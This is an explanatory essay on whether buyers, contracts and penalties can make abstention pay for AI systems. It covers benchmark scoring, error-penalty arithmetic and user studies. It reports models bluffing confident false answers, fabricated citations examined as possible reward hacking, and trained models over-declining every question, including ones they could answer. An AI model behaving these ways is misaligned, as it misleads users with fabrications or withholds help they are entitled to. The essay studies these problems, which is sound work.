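# Can buyers and contracts make it pay for AI to say "I don't know"?

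## What abstention is and why models guess instead

Chatbots and other AI systems built on language models sometimes give false answers that read like true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. A system can avoid many of them through abstention, which means declining to answer when it is unlikely to be right. Models often guess instead, partly because the people who test, buy and use them have tended to reward answers over admissions of ignorance. If guessing earns companies more than saying "I don't know", they have a reason to build systems that guess, but buyers, insurers or courts may be able to change that incentive.

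In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three different wrong answers. DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy", while one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Suppose a clerk with an unpaid invoice marked PGGB asks two systems what the letters mean. One bluffs, and the clerk pays the wrong company. The clerk may not find out for a month, if ever, and until then the vendor of that system has a satisfied customer. The other system replies that it does not know and asks where the letters appeared. The clerk loses a few minutes, and the vendor has charged for a reply that looks like a failure. Much of the harm from the honest reply therefore falls on the vendor, even though it is the clerk who suffers from a bluff.

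### The terms

Abstention is declining to answer, or handing the question to a person, because the system's confidence in its answer is too low. A policy refusal is declining because someone has judged the request harmful or forbidden, even if the system could answer correctly. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a poison that it could describe accurately. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts both as abstention, whereas *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of money, because a buyer who rewarded every refusal would also reward those that have nothing to do with accuracy. Abstaining can also include asking for missing information. In one example from *AbstentionBench*, an owner asks how much prednisone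 to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight, which a good system would ask for.

Two numbers describe how a system abstains. Suppose it receives 100 questions, answers 70 and gets 7 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. Its selective error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 7 out of 70, or 10%. Neither number means much alone, because a system that answers only the easiest question in a hundred can have no errors. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which here is 63%. Another system that answered all 100 questions and got 66 right would score higher on accuracy while giving 34 wrong answers instead of 7.

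A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration makes good abstention possible but is not the same thing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong, attach 0% confidence to every answer, and still be perfectly calibrated. A model does not have to be very capable to recognise its own limits. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how confident it should be in its answer.

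### Why training leaves gaps

Developers first pretrain a language model by fitting a probability distribution to a very large body of text. False statements in that text are one source of hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should produce falsehoods even if every training sentence were true and many were admissions of ignorance.

Their proof turns writing into sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random from all the plausible errors, of which there are N. Use the model to sort the pile: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/N, and an error otherwise. The theorem then relates the two error rates:

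error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two corrections

The corrections are small when errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities meet a weak form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. The factor of two arises because the model generates each falsehood that passes the sorting test with probability above 1/N, while that falsehood makes up only 1/(2N) of the pile. Valid statements that fail the test also lead to errors. A calibrated model must put about as much total probability on low-scoring statements as the training distribution does, and since few of those statements are valid, most of that probability lands on falsehoods.

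So errors should be rare where a pattern separates true from false, as in spelling, and common where no pattern does, as with birthdays. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen once to estimate how many remain unseen.

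The theorem covers only pretrained models. Developers train models further before release, and this training can teach a model to decline to answer, so the fact that released models still guess needs another explanation.

### Why accuracy scoring favours the guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, "I don't know" always scores zero, while a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. However unsure the model is, some guess has a chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. A student taking a hard exam with no penalty for wrong answers has the same incentive to guess.

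The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and its rubric could put an unhelpful admission of ignorance (3 or 4) below a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6). Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so a technique that reduces hallucinations but also lowers accuracy makes a model look worse.

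Scoreboards have begun to change since then. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight in its composite index to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to a low hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined, so the system with 7 errors and 30 abstentions has a rate of 7 out of 37, or 19%. Because accuracy carries twice the weight, there is still a considerable incentive to guess.

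A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Wei and colleagues wanted models to skip questions when they were not confident. Developers often quote only the accuracy. Kalai and colleagues ran the older o4-mini and the more cautious GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

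| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. (OpenAI had published a similar result in 2025, in which o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the cautious model got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%.) With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the bare questions did not reflect a lack of knowledge. The instruction raised its right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, adding almost ten errors for each extra right answer. An accuracy score does not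 penalize those errors. GPT-5-mini was cautious only by comparison, since its selective error rate on the bare questions was still 57%, against 79% for o4-mini.

### Does the reward cause the guessing?

Scoring favours guessing, and the most direct evidence that this causes models to guess comes from experiments that change the reward during training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a standard set of factual questions. With only a prompt that allowed it to decline, the model was right on 38.7% of questions, wrong on 55.3%, and declined 6.0%. After training with one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, it was right on 56.3%, wrong on 43.7%, and never declined. After training that also deducted a point for each error, it was right on 34.9%, wrong on 11.5%, and declined 53.6%.

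I take two lessons from these figures.

The reward changed behaviour greatly in both directions, and the right size of penalty is hard to find. The same penalty made a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decline 83% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Training on right and wrong alone also reduced Llama's errors.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from in cases where they should have abstained, though these systems date from early 2025 or before. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters before and after the later stages of training, and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi's verdict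 on whether reward caused the rise is "possibly, but not proven". The models could simply have been obeying a request for sources, and the rise was no steeper where fabrication was most tempting, although Naboulsi had predicted it would be.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of OpenAI's account, raises a more radical objection. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so a model that guesses isn't holding back an alternative, and incentives change only the style of its output. This may be right about how models work internally, but it matters less to a buyer, because "I don't know" is also text and the buyer needs it to appear in the right places. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it largely did. Compared with prompting alone, the penalty reduced Llama's wrong answers by 43.8 points and its right answers by only 3.8 points.

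### Stating the price of an error

If scoring is the problem, changing it should reward caution. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on four models that were then at the frontier, using a simple consistency check. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The researchers ran the models with and without the check, first on the bare questions and then with the scoring rule written into each question, which they call an open rubric. Each cell below gives the result without the check, then with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, as accuracy minus the score with a one-point penalty.

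| Model | Accuracy, bare question | Error rate, bare question | Score, stated rule without penalty | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

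On questions asked without the rule, the check cut errors by between a third and two thirds but lowered headline accuracy by 3 to 13 points. With the rule stated, the check raised every score. The gains without a penalty should count for somewhat less, because there the researchers replaced the check with a step that picks the better of two answers. Those gains reflect a second attempt and not abstention, so the last column is the real test.

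Stating the penalty helped even without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the one-point penalty and 0.18 when it did. But the models adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher. The check also costs money because each question takes two answers and a judgement, so someone has to be willing to pay for it.

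Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests resemble real life in one important way: users rarely state a confidence threshold, the minimum probability of being right at which they would want an answer. That threshold depends on the penalty for an error, which outside a benchmark is money that someone loses.

### Whose money is at stake

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a bank's website whether a transfer abroad will incur a fee. The customer is the consumer, who pays the fee if the chatbot wrongly answers no, and who usually cannot tell how often it is wrong. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that buys the system and offers it to users. It pays staff to take the questions that the chatbot hands over. The vendor is the company that sold the bank the chatbot, and its contract determines whether it earns anything from a handoff. The vendor often gets the underlying model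 from a separate model developer, which sells the same model to many other firms and competes for their business partly on benchmark scores.

An insurer may cover the bank's or the vendor's losses and can charge less for a system that makes fewer costly mistakes. The state decides who is liable for a wrong answer, writes banking rules, and buys AI systems itself.

For these parties, the two kinds of failure have different costs. Every handoff adds to the bank's wage bill. A wrong answer costs the bank money only if the customer notices it, complains and is reimbursed, and it costs the vendor or the developer money only if a contract or a court passes the cost along. Another concern is that customers would abandon a chatbot that declined too often.

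OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences. Prices, warranties, insurance premiums and damages can give those differences a monetary value. Which of the parties that set these amounts can set them so that a system that declines to answer at the right times earns more than one that guesses?

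## When declining to answer pays: the arithmetic of errors

Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. A system that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is more than zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A penalty of 1 sets it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With no penalty, as in accuracy scoring, it is zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can set the same threshold by giving t points for declining and nothing for an error. The two schemes are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected points, but language models treat them differently.

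C. K. Chow worked out this rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), long before language models. A machine that reads handwritten digits, for example, can reject a smudged one and leave it to a clerk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's rule as abstaining whenever the expected loss from a prediction exceeds the loss from rejecting. If the loss is E for an error and A for a rejection, and p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is better when (1 − p)E is less than A. This is the same as p > 1 − A/E, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

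### A buyer with people to fall back on

Many buyers have staff who can take over a question that the system declines. Say that a right answer is worth V to the buyer, a wrong one costs D, and a handoff costs h in staff time. If the staff always get the answer right, a handoff is worth V − h. Letting the system answer is worth pV − (1 − p)D, which is the better choice when

p > (V − h + D) / (V + D), or equivalently p > 1 − h / (V + D)

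The second form is Chow's rule again. The buyer loses h when the AI abstains and V + D when it makes an error, because the buyer then misses out on a right answer and also suffers the damage.

If V is $10, D is $30 and h is $6, the bank's chatbot should answer a question about transfer fees when it is more than 85% likely to be right. If the bank had no staff to take over, the threshold would be 75%, because declining would be worth nothing instead of $4. If each handoff cost $2 instead of $6, the threshold would rise to 95%. Staff also make mistakes, and if they got 5% of cases wrong, the 85% threshold would fall to 80%.

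The damage from an error is the hardest of these amounts to estimate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines the price of an error as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid it. Zellinger and Thomson suggest more than $100 for an error in a hospital's medical notes and perhaps $1 for one in an online shop's search results. If a handoff costs $6, the hospital should require at least 94% confidence before accepting an answer, while the shop should never hand anything off.

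They also estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis, which comes out far below the harm an error can do. They put the cost of a malpractice suit at $500,000. A doctor faces one about every 13.5 years, or once in roughly 100,000 diagnoses, and two thirds of suits follow a genuine error. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, only about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so the average error costs $333. That figure leaves out whatever patients lose in the other 1,499 cases.

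The bank's own incentives can be distorted in the same way. Suppose customers notice only 30% of the chatbot's errors, and the bank can't tell the rest from good answers. An error then costs the bank an average of $12 instead of $40, and its best threshold falls from 85% to 50%. The bank then has little reason to demand more caution from its vendor, because its customers bear most of the cost of errors.

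### The vendor's sum

The vendor neither receives V nor pays D, so its threshold depends on the contract. Say it earns a fee f for each answer that passes as right and g for each handoff. Someone detects a share q of its errors, and for each of those the vendor loses the fee and pays a penalty K. On average it earns f − (1 − p)q(f + K) by answering, against g by declining. It does better to answer when

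p > 1 − (f − g) / (q(f + K))

A buyer who wants the vendor to apply a threshold t can rearrange this to find the penalty:

K = (f − g) / (q(1 − t)) − f

With a $1 fee, no payment for handoffs and 30% of errors detected, the penalty must be about $21 to produce the bank's 85% threshold. If the vendor gets 50 cents for each handoff, a penalty of about $10 is enough. The table shows how the required penalty changes with the share of errors detected.

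| Share of errors detected | Penalty if handoffs earn nothing | Penalty if handoffs earn $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5.67 | $2.33 |
| 30% | $21.22 | $10.11 |
| 10% | $65.67 | $32.33 |
| 1 in 1,500 | $9,999 | $4,999 |

The last row uses Zellinger and Thomson's estimate of how often diagnostic errors lead to lawsuits. At that rate, a $500,000 suit would be a large enough penalty for a fee of up to about $50, if the vendor had to pay it. The required penalty is proportional to the fee, so a vendor that doubles its prices should face double the penalty.

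Withholding the fee for detected errors achieves very little by itself. If 30% of errors are detected, an answer that is certain to be wrong still earns the vendor an average of 70 cents on a $1 fee.

To see how the contract affects a whole workload, suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100 questions. It has a 98% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, a 90% chance on each of another 20 and a 60% chance on each of the last 20. The bank's column below leaves out payments to and from the vendor.

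| What the system does | Value to the bank | Vendor's income: no penalty, unpaid handoffs | Vendor's income: $21 penalty, unpaid handoffs | Vendor's income: $10 penalty, $0.50 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | $552 | $97 | $26 | $63 |
| Hands off the 20 hardest | $752 | $79 | $59 | $79 |
| Hands off all 100 | $400 | $0 | $0 | $50 |

Handing off the 20 hardest questions is worth $200 to the bank, but without a penalty it costs the vendor $18. Both penalties make handing them off the vendor's best choice. Paying for handoffs also reduces the vendor's risk under the contract, with expected penalties of about $10 instead of $20.

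The bottom right corner shows the drawback. Under that contract, a vendor that passes every question to the bank's staff earns $50 without running a model, and answering the 80 easier questions earns it only $29 more. If computing and checking those answers costs more than $29, the vendor makes more money by declining everything. Paying for handoffs with no penalty makes this worse. The handoff fee would have to be 95.5 cents to produce an 85% threshold, so even an answer certain to be correct would earn the vendor just 4.5 cents more than declining.

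A buyer who pays for handoffs therefore needs a coverage floor, such as paying for them only if the system answers at least 75% of questions. But if the questions get harder and the system can answer only 60% of them with enough confidence, the vendor must guess on another 15% of the questions or lose its handoff fees. The buyer could reduce this risk by setting the floor somewhat below the coverage it saw in a trial and revising it when the mix of questions changes.

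### When losing the customer is the penalty

Contract penalties might be unnecessary if customers leave vendors that give them false answers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) analyses a market that works this way. Competing firms buy answers from model developers, check them, and resell them to users. Each firm chooses a model with a known price and hallucination rate, then decides how much effort to put into checking. More effort lowers the hallucination rate exponentially, but each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

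Users cannot see the effort. They do notice every hallucination, and they leave for good after the first one. Some users have more at stake than others, gaining more from a right answer and losing more from a false one, but all of them get the same contract. A firm will make the effort only if

cost of effort ≤ δ × reduction in hallucination rate × value of keeping the customer

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm cares about the next period compared with this one. In a spot market, where nobody expects repeat business, δ is zero and no firm checks anything. Competition drives the price down to what the firm pays for the model, and firms compete only on which model they use. When customers might return, the price has to include a profit above the cost of checking, because a firm that makes no money from a customer loses nothing when that customer leaves.

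Iyidogan and Ozkes's main theorem is that firms check more as the share of high-stakes users rises, as long as everyone is patient enough for the market to exist. They infer that AI services in law and medicine will be more reliable and more expensive.

In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, low-stakes users gain 1 from a right answer and lose 1.5 from a hallucination, while high-stakes users gain 3 and lose 10. One model costs 0.05 and hallucinates 20% of the time, and the other costs 0.30 and hallucinates 13% of the time. With δ at 0.95, firms buy the cheaper model and check its answers more heavily as the share of high-stakes users rises, then switch to the better model once that share passes 26%. Checking effort levels off at about 1.97. Iyidogan and Ozkes put the hallucination rate at that effort level below 2%, but their formula gives about 5% for the cheaper model. The price at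 that level is 0.87, almost exactly what the service is worth to a low-stakes user, so any further checking would drive those users away.

The result depends heavily on users noticing every hallucination, which the clerk with the PGGB invoice might not do. If users notice only some errors, the threat of leaving is weaker, and the firm needs a larger profit per customer to make the same effort worthwhile. In the numerical example, the price that sustains an effort of 1.97 with the cheaper model rises from 0.87 to 1.27 if users notice 30% of errors, and to 2.40 if they notice 10%. The service is worth only 0.87 to a low-stakes user and 2.35 to a high-stakes one, so low-stakes users would not buy it at 1.27 and nobody would buy it at 2.40. This is a problem for the prediction about medicine, where a patient may take years to discover a wrong diagnosis.

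The model also leaves out abstention, since firms reduce errors only by checking. If users left as readily after an "I don't know" as after a hallucination, the fear of losing them would give firms no reason to decline to answer. On the other hand, new users in the model know nothing about a firm's record, so each error loses the firm only one customer. Public reviews could make that penalty much larger.

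### Whether models respond to a penalty

A company penalized under a contract has to change how its model behaves, and the easiest way would be to state the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy* with 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They allowed the models to abstain and set penalties of up to 100 points, the highest of which implies that a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

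Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also found that abstention hardly changed as they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100. They then asked each model for its confidence and discarded any answer below the threshold, rather than leaving the model to choose when to abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence was off by about 50 percentage points on average.

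Some prompts do change behaviour. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined stated payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and a short list of honesty principles. Removing the payoffs raised the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 76%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 36% to 43%.

Raising the reward for declining changed the model's behavior much more than raising the penalty for wrong answers. The researchers began with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 70% sure. To see what the model was withholding, they made it guess whenever it declined. It had withheld 48% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Raising the penalty to 100 points moved the threshold to 99.4%, but the model still withheld only 47% of its wrong answers. When they instead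 raised the reward for declining to 40 points, it withheld 78% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. This was still far from the best strategy, which was never to answer, because declining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models to separate the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Without it, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have increased it. These models seem to respond to the suggestion that they may decline, but only slightly to the stakes. Larger models may be somewhat better,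 since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough.

Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. A vendor could therefore measure confidence and apply the threshold itself.

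Moon tested a version of this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusting that probability using questions with known answers, and releasing only the answers above the threshold. Coverage fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The adjustment did not always transfer to new questions. When Moon fitted it on general trivia and applied it to a set with many obscure facts, the system did worse at the 75% threshold than one that declined everything. A vendor using this method would probably need a sample of the buyer's own questions with checked answers.

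Training changes behaviour much more than prompting does, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a similar reward but varied the penalty for an error, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard problems from a standard mathematics test. The last column uses the bank's figures from earlier, where a right answer is worth $10, an error costs $30 and a handoff is worth $4.

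| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | $544 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | $713 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | $684 |

The mild penalty nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by one point. For a buyer with the bank's costs, it was also worth more than the heavy penalty, which made the model decline many problems it could have solved. On a set of logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made another model decline everything.

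*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for declining instead, and tested two small models on medical exam questions. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for declining, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its errors from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell from 67.5% to 48%. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model declined every question. Before training, it got fewer than half the questions right and would have scored below zero by answering them all, so the reward for declining was higher than anything it was likely to get by trying. A generous handoff fee can have the same effect on a vendor with a poor product. Even the trained Qwen model would be worth only $335 per 100 questions at the bank's costs, less than the $400 from giving every question to staff.

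Training also builds a single penalty for wrong answers into a model, which the developer may sell to many deployers who lose different amounts from such answers. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to solve this by training one model on a range of penalties and stating the relevant one in each prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately for each penalty.

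They had more success with a cascade, which sends each problem to the most cautious model first and passes any it declines to progressively bolder ones. The full cascade got 90.0% of the mathematics problems right and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Without the boldest model, it got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and declined the other 4.6%. The shorter cascade would be worth about $698 per 100 problems to the bank, and the full one about $601. A vendor could therefore serve buyers with different costs by stopping the same cascade at different points.

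## How users react to "I don't know"

A vendor whose system declines to answer at the right times could still lose money if users dislike it and leave. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a 2025 article for The Conversation, University of Sheffield researcher Wei Xing argued that users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered even 30% of queries with "I don't know".

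The prediction rests on an estimate and an anecdote. Xing derives the 30% from Kalai and colleagues' analysis of rare facts such as birthdays. That analysis implies little about how often a chatbot would have to decline a request to rewrite an email. The anecdote comes from an air-quality monitoring project Xing takes part in in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with the display when it flagged uncertain measurements than when it showed confident readings, even ones that later proved inaccurate. Xing doesn't say how much engagement fell, and ignoring a display is a much smaller step than giving up a chatbot.

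Xing could still be right. The argument is that people dislike hearing "I don't know" and that they dislike it enough to leave. The first claim has much better evidence than the second.

### How people rate a system that declines

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. For one group, the system answered every question, and half of its answers were deliberately false. For the other four groups, it declined two or four questions, with or without giving a reason, and half of its remaining answers were deliberately false.

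The bare reply was "I'm unable to answer that question." Other replies added that the system had found too little relevant information, or that the information conflicted. Nahar and colleagues call all these replies refusals, but the stated reasons make them abstentions. A participant who was given no reason could easily have mistaken the reply for a policy refusal.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of each answer on a similar scale.

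| System | Satisfaction: true answer | Satisfaction: false answer | Satisfaction: declined | Perceived accuracy: true answer | Perceived accuracy: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Declines 2 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Declines 2 of 18, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Declines 4 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
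| Declines 4 of 18, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

People liked true answers most, false answers less, and no answer least. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they hadn't simply believed them.

As a scoring rule, these ratings are even worse than accuracy, which gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. Wrong answers scored between 1.1 and 1.8 points higher than abstentions, so a system that maximised satisfaction would guess even when it was certain to be wrong. Better judgement about when to decline would not solve this. If the first system had replaced four of its nine falsehoods with a bare "I'm unable to answer" and kept all its true answers, its average satisfaction at these ratings would have fallen from 3.38 to about 2.99.

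Giving a reason for declining helped only when the system rarely declined. It raised satisfaction with a declined question by 0.68 points when the session had two such questions, but by a statistically insignificant 0.18 points when it had four. Even with two explained abstentions, average satisfaction over the session was 3.21, compared with 3.38 for the system that always answered, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

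Declining some questions did not make a system's other answers more credible to participants, who rated them as no more accurate than the answers of the system that never declined. They had no reason to rate them higher, because half the answers were false in every group. Since declining was not a sign of reliability in this experiment, the result is not evidence about whether people would recognise such a sign if it were real.

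In the most awkward result for Xing, participants disliked the individual abstentions but barely held them against the system. At the end, they rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future. The system that never declined scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found a classifier that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

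People with a strong need for cognitive closure, the desire for definite answers, did mind when a system declined to answer. Among them, the system that never declined scored 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a vendor that tried to please them would be giving more bluffs to users who are less able to spot them.

All participants received $2.94, so believing a false answer did not reduce their pay. They also did not learn during the study which answers were false. A bank customer who acts on a wrong answer about fees could lose money and might then discover the error.

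### When mistakes cost money

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game so that errors cost participants money. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

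For one group, the system was right about 70% of the time and its confidence was a useful guide throughout. A second group had the same experience except for five confidently wrong answers after the tenth question. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for the first, and judged the system's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the first. When the researchers varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen five still bet only 5.3 cents on the last 20 questions, while people who had seen none bet 6.8 cents.

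A third group saw five right answers for which the system stated low confidence. Their bets fell much less than those of the group that saw confidently wrong answers, but they earned only slightly more on the questions that followed. They averaged 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for that group and 5.2 cents for the first group. Users may react more strongly to confident errors than to underconfidence, even when the two reduce their earnings by similar amounts.

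The system in this game never declined, and participants couldn't switch to another one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a market by asking people to pay. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

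| Errors seen | Average bid | Value of a try if the error rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the tool's success rate. From the best tool to the worst, the value of a try fell by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the prompt themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered their bids for the better tools. If these bids are typical, a vendor that reduces its tool's errors can recover less than a third of what the improvement is worth to users. Anthis and colleagues did not offer a tool that declined to answer, so nobody knows what these participants would have paid for one.

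Money also makes people a little more willing to say "I don't know" themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions on which the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. Participants could decline any question. In one experiment without money at stake, they declined 44% of questions when they had no AI to consult and 3% when they did.

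In a later experiment, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, with a reminder before every question. Among people with access to the AI, these stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8%. People without the AI declined 41% of questions at the same stakes. The stakes made people warier of the AI, but they still trusted it far too much. A system that guesses instead of saying "I don't know" may therefore also lead users to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

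### Finding out that an answer was wrong

Participants in the betting game learned the truth straight away, but the clerk who paid the wrong company might wait a month to learn it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time, or always wrong.

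When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they had no way of knowing which kind they had. They followed the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

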